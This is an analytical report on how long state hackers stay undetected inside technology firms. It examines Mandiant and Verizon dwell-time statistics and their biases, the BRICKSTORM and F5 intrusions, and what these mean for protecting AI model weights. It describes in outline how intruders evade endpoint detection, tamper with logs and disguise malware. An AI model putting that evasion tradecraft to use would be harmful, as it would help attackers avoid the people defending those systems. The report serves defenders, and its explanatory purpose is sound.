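# Dwell time and who detects state intrusions into technology firms

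## What dwell time measures and who can raise the alarm

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first access to an organisation's systems and someone detecting the intrusion. Most figures come from incident responders, specialists whom firms hire to investigate and clear up break-ins. Mandiant, a Google-owned company, has published statistics on its cases since 2010, one of the longest such series.

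A state intruder is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Technology firms attract such groups because they own valuable designs and source code and hold keys to other people's systems. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes how UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group, broke into a provider of online software. From there it reached a US legal organisation and a US government body, and took files on national security and international trade. When an intrusion spreads like this, several organisations have a chance to notice it, and the firm where it began may not be the first to do so.

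### One intrusion, date by date

Suppose a state intruder targets a software firm. On 3 March it uses an unpatched flaw to get into the firm's VPN gateway, the device staff use to connect from home. Over the following weeks it spreads through the network, stealing an administrator's password and reaching the servers that hold the source code. On 12 May it starts exfiltration (copying data out of the victim's systems), and by 20 May it has everything it came for. It stays to copy new code as the firm writes it. On 9 September an engineer notices that an administrator's account signed in at three in the morning while its owner was on holiday. Investigators shut the intruder out on 27 September, and the firm tells the public on 14 November.

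| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First access to start of exfiltration | 3 March to 12 May | 70 |
| End of exfiltration to detection | 20 May to 9 September | 112 |
| First access to detection (dwell time) | 3 March to 9 September | 190 |
| Detection to removal | 9 to 27 September | 18 |
| First access to removal | 3 March to 27 September | 208 |
| Detection to public disclosure | 9 September to 14 November | 66 |
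| First access to public disclosure | 3 March to 14 November | 256 |

A news story about this firm could truthfully give 190, 208 or 256 days, depending on which period the reporter measures. Only the 190-day figure is dwell time, which ends at detection. The intruder still has access for another 18 days while the investigators look for every way in before closing any of them. Dwell time also doesn't show when the theft happened. If the copying had begun on 8 September, it would still be 190 days.

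Hand-off time can also be confused with dwell time. It is the time between one criminal group breaking in and passing the access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 22 seconds for 2025. This figure measures how closely criminal groups cooperate and doesn't show how quickly victims notice a break-in.

The start date of an intrusion is uncertain because investigators infer it afterwards from whatever traces survive. In practice, they count from the earliest evidence they can find, so if older traces have gone, the measured dwell time is too short. An intrusion that nobody ever detects has no end date, so it has no dwell time and cannot be included in the statistics.

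### Median and mean

Five hypothetical intrusions have dwell times of 5, 9, 12, 34 and 640 days. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, here 12 days. The mean, or average, is the sum divided by the count, here 700 / 5 = 140 days.

No firm in the group had an intruder for close to the mean of 140 days. Four noticed within five weeks, and the fifth took 21 months. If the longest case had lasted 1,280 days, the mean would rise to 268 days and the median would still be 12. Without that case, the mean drops to 15. The median is therefore a fair guide to the typical case, but it is nearly useless to anyone concerned about the longest intrusions.

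Published figures mix medians and averages. Mandiant gives a median of 14 days for all its 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage. The edition for executives, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), gives an average of 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder come back. The difference between the 122-day median and the 393-day average is not meaningful.

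### Who raises the alarm

Mandiant sorts its cases by who found the first evidence. Internal detection means the victim's own staff or tools found it, as the engineer did on 9 September. External notification means an outsider, such as a customer, a security company or the police, told the victim. Adversary notification means the intruder told the victim, usually in a ransom note. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) counts ransom notes as external notification, while the 2026 edition has one chart that separates the two categories and another that combines them. A percentage for "external" detection may therefore include many cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from the intruder.

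Extortionists who lock a firm's files or threaten to publish them announce themselves because they can't get paid until the firm knows about the attack. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of adversary notifications to extortionists who profit from moving quickly.

A spy has the opposite incentive. The access itself is valuable, and it keeps yielding information for as long as the victim suspects nothing. An announcement would prompt the firm to change its passwords and repair the flaw, and it would expose methods that the same group may be using on other victims. Mandiant's investigators have seen espionage groups try to stay hidden by deleting traces, using little malware of their own and disguising what they do use as ordinary products.

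Even state intruders who want money do not always reveal themselves. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to bring in revenue, and these workers keep quiet because their salaries stop when the employer finds out. The alarm about a state intruder will therefore normally have to come from the victim or an outsider, and each can notice only the activity visible to them.

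### What the victim can see

A firm monitors its own systems through telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce of activity on them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with counterparts in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, recommends that the record of an event include the exact time, the account, the addresses at both ends of the connection and the command that someone ran.

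On laptops and servers, much of this work falls to endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a machine and flags what looks malicious. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum on the adoption of EDR by US agencies, describes it as continuous monitoring combined with automatic rules for analysis and response. The rules are good at catching known malware. They are much less effective against what practitioners call living off the land, where the intruder signs in with a stolen password and uses the administration tools already on the machine, because the resulting records look like ordinary work.

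EDR usually cannot run on appliances, which are closed devices or systems such as firewalls, VPN gateways and virtualization servers (machines that run many "virtual" computers on one set of hardware). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners call network devices prime targets, because so much traffic passes through them. NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, from February 2025, asks manufacturers to build in better records, since limited logging makes suspicious activity hard to spot. Progress seems slow, as an NCSC technical director complained in July 2026 that investigators often still have to reverse-engineer a compromised device to learn what happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*.

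An intruder working from an appliance can avoid EDR, as one technique described by Mandiant shows. Most firms have a domain controller, a server whose database holds the credentials for every account. An intruder who accesses that database on the server itself is likely to trigger the EDR there. But an intruder who controls the underlying virtualization server can take a snapshot of the running domain controller, attach the copied disk to their own virtual machine, and extract the database there. The domain controller's EDR doesn't record the theft because it happens outside that machine.

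Telemetry is also expensive to store, so organisations delete it after a set time, called the log retention period. Mandiant finds that many keep logs for 90 days to save money, and that detailed EDR activity records typically last 7 to 30 days, though the alerts often last 180 days or more. Some systems overwrite the oldest records when the disk is full. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that default retention periods are often too short, because some incidents take up to 18 months to discover.

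With 90 days of logs, the invented firm's oldest record on 9 September dates from 11 June, three weeks after the last of the source code left. The engineer has caught an intruder, but the firm cannot establish how the intruder got in or whether anything was taken. Mandiant could not determine how the intrusion began in 34% of its 2024 cases, which it considers a sign of weak logging and detection. A firm that does not know what was stolen may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

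The remaining tool is threat hunting, which means searching systems for signs of an intruder when no alarm has sounded. One method is to count how often each program or connection appears across thousands of machines and examine the rare ones. Mandiant recommends routine hunting, arguing that alerts alone will miss an intruder who behaves like an administrator. Hunting requires analysts who know what the firm's real administrators normally do, and they can search only the telemetry that the firm collected and kept.

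### What outsiders can see

If a firm keeps its email with a cloud provider that supplies access records, its staff can notice when someone reads one of the firm's mailboxes from an IP address none of them uses. They have an advantage in spotting this because they know their own habits better than the provider does. But they can't see inside the provider's systems, so when they report the access they can only guess at its cause.

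A security company sees intrusions at many clients. Google's threat analysts, who work with Mandiant, group related intrusions into "campaigns", each a series of break-ins at several targets in pursuit of one objective. They opened 83 campaigns in 2025 and update each with the traces that investigators find, such as file fingerprints and network addresses. The analysts can look for a trace at all the other clients, but only after someone has found it at one. A sign too faint for any single firm to act on may then become obvious by the third or fourth victim.

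An intelligence agency may be able to see the servers that an intruder uses to send commands and receive stolen files. Anyone watching such a server can list the organisations that connect to it, including those that do not know they are victims. The agency may still choose not to warn them, since a warning can reveal how it knows.

Governments can also get a view closer to the victim's. Young's memorandum gave US agencies 90 days to open their existing EDR systems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, or to discuss future arrangements with it, so that CISA could hunt for intruders across all the agencies. The memorandum does not cover private technology firms. An outside warning may give them little more than an address and a date, and they need their own telemetry to work out what happened.

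### Why the question matters for model weights

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research institute, singles out weights for protection because they are the product of the data, computing power and improvements in method that make an advanced model expensive to build. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

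A thief can skip all of that. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND adds that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that the weights may reveal it anyway. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

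Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice, and it cannot take the copy back. If the stolen files in the invented timeline were model weights instead of source code, an alarm before 12 May would prevent the theft. By the time of the 9 September alarm, a foreign government would have had the whole model for 16 weeks. That alarm would still have some value, because the developer could protect its next model and warn its own government about the stolen one.

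Two features of weights favour the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights are a discrete object that a developer can keep in a few guarded places, whereas research know-how is spread across conversations, documents and people's heads. Weights are also large. RAND puts those of frontier models in the terabytes, and expects that size to make an unauthorised copy easier to monitor or prevent, provided someone is watching the connection through which it leaves.

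## What incident-response statistics show and leave out

Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time for 2025 and its finding that victims found the first evidence in 52% of cases both cover criminals and spies together. The median for espionage was 122 days, but Mandiant doesn't publish how often victims of espionage noticed the intruder themselves. Anyone estimating how a technology firm would fare against a state intruder therefore has to use a mix of cases, and how those cases got into the sample matters a good deal.

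### Where the numbers come from

Mandiant's 2025 figures cover cases in which its consultants identified a targeted attack during that calendar year. An intrusion that began in 2022 but was identified in 2025 therefore counts as a 2025 case.

Mandiant describes its sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigation and publishes percentages rather than case counts, but the percentages are precise enough to estimate the counts. It breaks down dwell time separately for ransomware and for all other cases, and those shares fit a total of 412 cases, 54 of them ransomware. The regional shares fit 292 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 51 in Japan and the rest of Asia-Pacific. These are estimates from rounded numbers, but the scale is probably right.

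Some of the percentages represent very few organisations. High tech was the most common industry in Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 17% compared with 14.6% for finance, but 17% of 412 cases is about 70. About 25 intrusions lasted more than a year.

Regional figures vary widely from year to year because they rest on few cases. In Asia-Pacific, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 31% in 2024 to 49% in 2025, and the median dwell time rose from 6 days to 15. With 51 cases, the share moves by 18 points if nine more clients find the intruder themselves instead of hearing about it from someone else. These changes are too little evidence for broad conclusions about cyber defence in Asia.

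### Dwell time and detection in 2025

Victims found the first evidence in 52% of the intrusions, outsiders reported 34%, and the intruders announced the remaining 14%. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the first evidence, 25 days (26 in one chart) when an outsider did, and seven days when the intruder announced the intrusion.

Outsiders can report an intrusion only if the victim hasn't already caught it, which leaves them the harder cases. The gap between nine and 25 days therefore doesn't mean that outsiders are slow. If a firm's own tools caught every clumsy intruder within a week and missed every careful one, external notifications would have long dwell times however alert the outsiders were.

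About 42% of the intrusions were detected within a week and another 20% within a month, but 11.6% lasted more than six months. Half of the detected spies had been inside for more than four months. North Korean IT workers had the same median dwell time as the spies, and several of them kept their jobs for over a year.

The 122-day median covers intrusions that Mandiant classifies as espionage based on their motive. Six of the groups it counts as financially motivated were raising money for the North Korean government, so the median excludes their cases. There is no published median for state intruders as a whole.

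Mandiant breaks detection down by region and by whether the case involved ransomware, but it gives no separate split for espionage or for high tech. The best dataset available therefore lacks the most useful number for a technology firm, the share of state intruders that such firms find themselves.

### Why Verizon gets 24 days

The American telecommunications company Verizon compiles a much larger collection. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant counts its own cases, while Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers.

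The 2026 edition has no section on how victims discovered their breaches, so the latest figures come from the 2025 edition, where the attacker's own disclosure accounted for 96% of all discoveries. That share reflects how breaches are recorded more than how victims learn of them. Criminals publish the names of firms that refuse to pay, and Verizon explains that these postings are among the best sources of information on ransomware. A breach that enters the collection through such a posting is therefore counted as disclosed by the attacker.

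Verizon therefore excluded those breaches. The median dwell time for the rest was 24 days, based on 248 of the roughly 12,200 breaches in that edition. The equivalent median in the 2023 edition was 30 days, based on 93 breaches.

Verizon's figure of 24 days is ten days longer than Mandiant's median, and at least two differences in how they count cases help explain the gap. Verizon leaves out cases that the attackers announced, which tend to be short. It also counts an incident as a breach only when there is confirmation that an unauthorised person obtained data, whereas Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its investigations. If a firm removes an intruder on the second day, before any data is taken, the case lowers Mandiant's median but is not counted in Verizon's figure. The mix of victims also differs, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap each difference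 explains.

The two collections differ far more on ransomware, which featured in 48% of Verizon's breaches and 13% of Mandiant's investigations over almost the same twelve months. Both figures are right, but they describe different samples. Verizon's draws heavily on victims whom criminals have named in public, while Mandiant's consists of organisations that hired Mandiant, a rather expensive consultancy. Most dwell-time statistics depend on how much ransomware is in the sample, so they also depend on who collected it.

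Verizon attributes close to 15% of the breaches in its dataset to state-affiliated attackers, which would be well over a thousand cases. It hasn't published a breakdown of how those breaches were detected, which would be very valuable. Its analysts are also more cautious than most about trends. The 2025 edition compared the share of breaches that victims discovered within days with the share that took weeks or more, but drew no conclusion because the two were statistically too close.

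### Taking ransomware out

Spies don't send ransom notes, so excluding intruders who do brings the statistics closer to espionage cases. Mandiant publishes enough data to do this.

| | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investigations | 100% | 13% | 87% |
| Victim found it | 52% | 41% | 53% |
| Outsider reported it | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| Intruder announced it | 14% | 44% | 10% |
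| Dwell time of a week or less | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to six months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Six months to a year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| More than a year | 6.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. Of every 100 investigations, 13 involved ransomware, and the victims found 41% of those, or 5.3 cases. Victims found 52 of the 100, so they found 46.7 of the 87 cases without ransomware, or 54%. Mandiant reports 53%, and the difference is due to rounding.

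Excluding ransomware raises the share of intrusions that victims detect themselves by about one percentage point. Victims often notice ransomware, which is the noisiest kind of attack, but in 44% of ransomware cases the extortionist tells them first, and those cases count as external detection.

Intruders still announced 10% of the non-ransomware cases. Most of these were presumably extortion of another kind, in which criminals steal files and threaten to publish them without locking anything. Mandiant puts that at a further 10% of all investigations. If extortionists of this kind made all the remaining announcements, then removing them as well leaves 77 cases in every 100. Victims found between 58% and 61% of those and outsiders reported the rest. (The range arises because a couple of the extortion cases came to light in some other way, and the figures don't show which.)

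When intruders have no reason to announce themselves, victims find the first evidence in about six cases out of ten. That is better than the headline figure of 52%, but applying it to spies would be a mistake because they are a minority of the 77 cases. The cases also include payment fraud, cryptocurrency theft, North Korean IT workers, and break-ins at web servers where the intruder planted a foothold and did little else. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before, and Mandiant doesn't know the motive of another 37%.

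If espionage makes up 16% of cases, which is a rough guess, then 16 of the 77 are espionage. Victims found about 46 of the 77 and outsiders reported about 31, so either group could have detected all 16. The published totals are therefore compatible with an internal detection rate for espionage of anything from zero to 100%.

Dwell times hint at where the true figure falls in that range. Espionage cases are long, and cases that outsiders report are longer than those that victims find, so outsiders probably report a larger share of espionage cases than of all cases. The pattern also holds in Asia-Pacific, where the median dwell time was 38 days for cases that outsiders reported and 7 days for those that victims found. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell times there to stealthy intruders, including spies and fraudsters who spent months studying a firm's payments.

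that victims of espionage find the intruder themselves in fewer than six cases out of ten, though the figures can't show how many fewer.

Mandiant reports that the median dwell time for external notifications rose sharply, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of a surge in spies exposed by outsiders than it appears. The previous edition of its report counted ransom notes as external notifications, and victims who learned of an intrusion from the intruder in 2024 did so after a median of five days. If the 11-day figure includes those victims, much of the rise comes from moving them to a separate category.

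Ransomware also affects the median dwell time less than people tend to assume. The table shows that 40.5% of the other cases were discovered within a week and 59.2% within 30 days, so excluding ransomware would put the median between 8 and 30 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. The difference is in the longest cases, since 7% of non-ransomware cases lasted more than a year and no ransomware case did.

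### Intrusions that nobody has found yet

Suppose a state group broke into 100 firms two years ago. Half of them found the intruder after one month, and the other half will find it after 30 months. Investigators today would have only the first 50 cases, so the median, mean and maximum dwell time would all be one month. The data would leave out the 50 firms where the intruder is still reading email.

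| Time since the break-ins | Intrusions found | Median dwell time in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50 | 1 month |
| 24 months | 50 | 1 month |
| 31 months | 100 | 15.5 months |

The final median is halfway between 1 and 30 months because the cases split evenly. Annual reports would be even more misleading, because the first year's would give a median of one month and the third year's a median of 30. Readers would conclude that the group had become much stealthier, although it had done nothing new.

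This distortion fades if the group keeps breaking into new firms at a steady pace for many years, because each month's detections then combine the easy cases from one month ago with an equal number of hard cases from 30 months ago. It returns if the pace is rising. The hard cases detected today began 29 months before the easy ones, so if break-ins double every year, there are fewer hard cases by a factor of 2^(29/12), or about 5.3. Long intrusions then make up only one in 6.3 detections, or about 16%, although they make up half of all intrusions.

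Espionage may well be growing in this way. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups in Mandiant's data, which is consistent with such growth, but their share of groups is a poor measure of the number of break-ins.

About 25 of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data had lasted more than a year, so all of them were already under way at the end of 2024 but could not appear in that year's statistics. Some were the work of UNC1549, an Iranian espionage group that had kept its access to organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for anywhere from several months to over two years.

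An intruder who takes what it wants and leaves unnoticed may never enter the data. Waiting longer doesn't add these cases, and their absence affects the detection shares as well as the dwell times. There is no good way to estimate how many there are, but suppose, for illustration, that 50 intrusions are never discovered for every 100 that are. Victims would then find 35% of all intrusions instead of 52%, outsiders would report 23% instead of 34%, and a third would go undiscovered.

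The missing cases can hardly include extortion. They must be mostly quiet intrusions, so the statistics undercount espionage more than crime. Counting the missing cases would lengthen the 122-day median and lower any internal detection rate for spies.

### Who hires an investigator

If all of Mandiant's 500,000 hours went into the 412 cases, the average investigation took about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person. Few small firms can pay for that. Smaller organisations also tend to have less telemetry and fewer people to review it, so their absence from the data probably makes dwell times look shorter and internal detection look more common than they are across the economy.

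Incident-response statistics leave out intrusions that a large technology firm quickly stops on its own. If its security team sees a suspicious login on Monday morning and closes the account by lunch, the firm doesn't need a consultant. It brings Mandiant the intrusions that got further or that it couldn't explain. Leaving out the quick successes makes dwell times look too long and internal detection look too rare.

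How a victim learns of an intrusion can also affect whether it seeks outside help. A call from a government agency about foreign spies is alarming and often short on detail, which gives a board good reason to bring in specialists. The same firm might handle a minor alert from its own software in-house. If so, the data overstate the share of intrusions that victims learn about from outsiders. Some victims of espionage may also work only with their government, in which case they never appear in a consultancy's data.

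The net result of these effects can't be calculated. For the biggest technology firms, the largest effect is probably that the statistics leave out intrusions the firms caught quickly, so these firms may catch a higher share of ordinary intruders than Mandiant's 52%. This is less clear for spies, because a group that chooses its methods to avoid a well-equipped security team is caught quickly less often, which means fewer such cases are missing from the statistics.

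Verizon pools data from many contributors, which makes its sample less dependent on one firm's client list. The sample still leaves out undetected intrusions, because police forces, insurers and law firms also hear only about intrusions that somebody has noticed.

### Start dates lost with the logs

How much short log retention distorts dwell times depends on which figure one is looking at.

Five hypothetical espionage cases have true dwell times of 40, 80, 122, 250 and 600 days, with a median of 122 and a mean of 218. If 90 days of logs are the only evidence, investigators can't trace any intrusion back further than that, so they record the three longest as 90 days each. The median falls to 90 and the mean to 78.

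Lost logs would not change the 14-day median for all cases. A 600-day intrusion recorded as 90 days is still in the upper half of the list, so the middle value stays the same. Lost logs therefore distort the espionage figures most, along with averages such as the 393 days for BRICKSTORM.

The real loss is smaller than in the example, as an espionage median above 90 days suggests. After the victim's logs have gone, investigators can still date an intrusion from malware left on a disk, old backups and other companies' records. Spies also tamper with evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that deleted login records, altered the timestamps on files, and removed its malware from the disk while the program kept running in memory. Deleted evidence makes an intrusion look shorter, while a false timestamp could make it look shorter or longer, depending on the date the intruder chose.

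### The fall since 2015

The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and later to 14. The series begins before 2015.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Victim found it (days) | External notification (days) | Share that victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | not given | not given | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
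| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Dwell times have fallen sharply, but the share of intrusions that victims find themselves has gone up and down since 2015 with no clear trend. It was 62% in 2017 and 37% in 2022. Mandiant reads the latest rise, from 43% to 52%, as a sign that organisations see more of what happens on their systems. That may be right, but the share varies so much that it could rise nine points without anything having improved.

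The fall in dwell time is too large and steady to be noise. Part of it must be real progress, since the median for intrusions that victims found themselves fell from 56 days to nine, and that figure excludes cases revealed by ransom notes. But the mix of intruders in these cases may also have changed, which could explain some of the drop.

Median dwell time can change sharply when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that every spy goes unnoticed for 200 days and every extortionist for five. In a year with 60 spies and 40 extortionists, the median is 200 days. If the next year has 40 spies and 60 extortionists, the median falls to five days, even though no firm has become better at finding spies. Mandiant reasons the same way when it attributes the rise in its median from 11 to 14 days to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases. A larger share of criminal cases could likewise have pulled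 the median down.

Intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 32% of Mandiant's investigations in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025, and those lasting more than a year fell from 19% to 6%. These figures are better evidence than the median because spies are most likely to be found among the long intrusions. But the decline could reflect either faster detection or a rise in short intrusions. If the number of year-long intrusions stayed the same while the number of short ones tripled, the year-long share would fall by about as much.

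The most recent figures are slight evidence in the defenders' favour. Between 2024 and 2025 the espionage groups' share doubled, but the share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. The growth was in the one-to-six-month band, which contains the espionage median of 122 days. If most of the additional espionage intrusions had gone unnoticed for a year or more, the longest bands should have grown. However, the data exclude intrusions that haven't been found yet, and these may include the ones that will take longest to find.

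*M-Trends 2026* gives the median dwell time for espionage only for 2025, so it doesn't directly show whether spies are detected faster than they were in 2015. The median for detected espionage intrusions in 2025 was 122 days, compared with 146 days for intrusions of all kinds in 2015. If most of the 2015 cases were espionage, detection of spies has barely improved, but if few were, spies in 2015 probably stayed much longer than 146 days and the improvement is substantial.

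## Year-long intrusions at technology firms: BRICKSTORM and F5

Google and Mandiant followed one kind of intruder from victim to victim, which shows more about how spies stay hidden than statistics on hundreds of unrelated cases do. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025 at legal firms, online software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms in the United States. The intruders used the BRICKSTORM backdoor to keep their access.

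Yoder and colleagues attribute the activity to UNC5221 and closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. Google now calls UNC5221 ARMORY CASTLE, as in its *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026). Volexity, an American security firm, calls its group VerdantBamboo and considers it to overlap with UNC5221, Microsoft's Clay Typhoon and CrowdStrike's Warp Panda, according to The Hacker News (2026). These groups do not match exactly because each company defines its own from the intrusions it has seen.

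Source code is useful to such a group because the group may find flaws in it that the maker doesn't know about and use them against everyone who runs the product. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, likened this to a skeleton key, according to CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign*.

### What the 393-day average can support

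The intruders went undetected for a mean of 393 days. Yoder and colleagues do not give the number of victims included in that mean, a median, a range or a separate figure for technology firms.

The mean still puts a limit on how far a few extreme cases could explain it, because the group is fairly new. Greig (2026), in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, dates its activity to October 2023. If no intrusion began before then, none could have lasted more than about 724 days when Yoder and colleagues published on 24 September 2025. Let p be the share of intrusions that lasted more than six months, or 183 days. The mean is as high as it can be when all of those lasted 724 days and all the others lasted 183, so

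724p + 183(1 − p) ≥ 393

and p is at least 210/541, or about 39%. Of all Mandiant's 2025 cases, only 11.6% lasted that long.

The same calculation for a full year gives a minimum of only 8%, so a mean of 393 days doesn't establish that most victims had the intruder for a year. The true share is probably much higher than 8%, since the calculation assumes the most lopsided spread of cases possible. But the minimums would be lower if some of the related groups were active before October 2023.

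In many cases the logs from the time of entry had also expired, so some of the intrusions were probably longer than recorded.

### Why nothing raised an alarm

The intruders installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on appliances that cannot run EDR. Mandiant found it on devices from several manufacturers, and most consistently on VMware's vCenter and ESXi, which manage and run virtual servers. Many firms have no complete list of their appliances, don't monitor them, and often don't send their logs to the central system that analysts search. Someone who looked through the files on an infected appliance could easily have missed the backdoor, because the intruders gave it the names, and sometimes the functions, of the appliance's own software.

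From the appliance, the intruders signed in to other machines with valid credentials, so the sign-ins looked like normal work to security software. Malware on network devices had probably captured some of the passwords. Others came from a password vault the intruders had already opened, or from a script that contained a password.

In several cases, the intruders stole source code by signing in to the web page of the firm's own code store and downloading whole projects as ZIP files, as its developers might. To read email, they used a permission in Microsoft's cloud that allows an approved application to open any mailbox in the organisation. At some victims, they chose the mailboxes of developers and system administrators.

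Some of these actions did leave records. Yoder and colleagues reproduce one log in which an intruder copies a domain controller, including its database of credentials, at 03:37 and deletes the copy 28 minutes later. Another log shows an account that existed for less than 13 minutes, just long enough to install BRICKSTORM. Anyone looking for this kind of activity would have found the entries suspicious. But such entries trigger an alert only if someone has written a rule to detect them, and few people would think to write one before seeing the technique used.

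The group also made it much harder for Mandiant to use traces found at one client to search the others. Mandiant never saw it use the same malware file or command server at two victims, so a file fingerprint from one victim was useless at another. Volexity noticed that the group used only a few addresses per victim and customised the backdoor for each device.

In several cases the intruders had removed the backdoor before anyone searched for it, and investigators learned of it only by examining old backups. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting business, told reporters that BRICKSTORM might have been on a system for a year and a half before the intruders deleted it in January or April, CyberScoop reported. A victim with 90 days of logs could have reviewed only the last 23% of an intrusion of average length. In many of these investigations, Mandiant could not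 establish how the intruders got in. In at least one investigation, it found that they had used a zero-day, a flaw that intruders exploit before the vendor has a patch for it.

Detection didn't always end an intrusion either. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started, with a timer that kept it from contacting its command server for months, so a few quiet weeks wouldn't have proved that they were gone. They were evidently watching the investigators.

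### How victims found BRICKSTORM

The files differed, but the program inside them had recurring features, such as particular code sequences and internal function names. Analysts can describe such features in a YARA rule, a pattern that a scanner looks for in files. Yoder and colleagues consider these rules the most effective way to find BRICKSTORM on appliances. They published theirs, and Mandiant released a scanning script for devices that don't have YARA installed.

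Some backup products can run YARA rules over everything they have stored, and Mandiant knows of multiple customers who found BRICKSTORM this way. A backup may still contain the backdoor after the intruder has deleted it from the appliance, and it may also outlast the logs. But finding the backdoor in a backup doesn't show what the intruder did, and organisations delete old backups too.

The other approach was to hunt for unusual behaviour. Mandiant's checklist starts with an inventory of every appliance, including any that should have been switched off years ago. An appliance's management address should normally contact the internet only to download updates or send crash reports to the manufacturer, so any other internet connection from it deserves investigation. Appliances should also rarely sign in to Windows computers. Hunters can check both in firewall and Windows server logs, without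 installing anything on the appliance. One Windows record of sign-ins often goes back much further than the standard logs, which helps when the intrusion is a year old.

It is hard to say who found these intrusions. If a customer's staff scan their backups and find BRICKSTORM, this would presumably count as internal detection, because the victim's own tools produced the first evidence. But the staff knew what to search for only because investigators had already analyzed the backdoor at another firm. A group's earliest victims have no detection rule to scan with. Yoder and colleagues do not explain how those victims came to suspect an intrusion, or how many of the victims found the intruder themselves.

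In the spring of 2025, the Belgian security company NVISO described variants of the BRICKSTORM backdoor at European businesses. When Google published its much broader account in September, Carmakal predicted that many organisations would use the new tools to discover intrusions, some still active and others long over. The Google and Mandiant researchers also said that many customers of the breached technology firms did not yet know that the intruders had reached them too.

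### A provider and its customer, at least 18 months

Volexity published one such investigation in June 2026, and The Hacker News quotes its findings at length. The investigation began in September 2025 at an organisation that Volexity does not name. VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* reports that unusual network traffic from a virtual appliance prompted it, but doesn't identify who noticed the traffic. The appliance ran Storage Sync, a file-storage product from Egnyte, and was infected with BRICKSTORM. Volexity concluded that the intruders had first got in at least 18 months earlier, by about March 2024.

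The intruders had occasionally accessed the appliance through the organisation's own VPN. They then used it as a relay to sign in to the organisation's Microsoft 365 accounts with stolen passwords. The sign-ins appeared to Microsoft to come from the organisation's network, so checking the sign-in records for unfamiliar addresses would not have revealed them. Volexity believes the intruders used the relay to blend in with normal traffic and to get past rules that restrict where people can sign in from.

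The intruders came back after the first clean-up. They used stolen administrator credentials to get into the firewall, gave themselves VPN access through it, and installed two more pieces of malware on another storage device. One was BRICKSTORM rewritten in a different programming language. A rule that searches for the original's code is unlikely to find the new version, so rewrites like this limit how long any published rule stays useful.

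Volexity eventually traced the intrusion to the organisation's managed services provider, a company that runs IT systems for others. BRICKSTORM had been on the provider's firewall since about the time it reached the customer's appliance, and Volexity believes the provider was the way in. Nothing in the published account suggests that the provider had noticed. The evidence came from an investigation at the customer, which had already removed the intruder once. If investigators had stopped at the first appliance, the provider's infection might have continued for much longer.

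### F5

F5, based in Seattle, makes BIG-IP, which distributes traffic among an organisation's servers and protects the applications on them. Its customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator dated 15 October, disclosed that a state intruder had maintained "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems, including the environment in which its engineers develop BIG-IP.

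The intruder took parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. F5 said that none of the undisclosed flaws it knew of was critical, and that it knew of no attacks using them. It had found no sign that the intruder had altered its code, and outside security firms reviewed and confirmed that conclusion. The US government still ordered its agencies to find and update their F5 products within a week.

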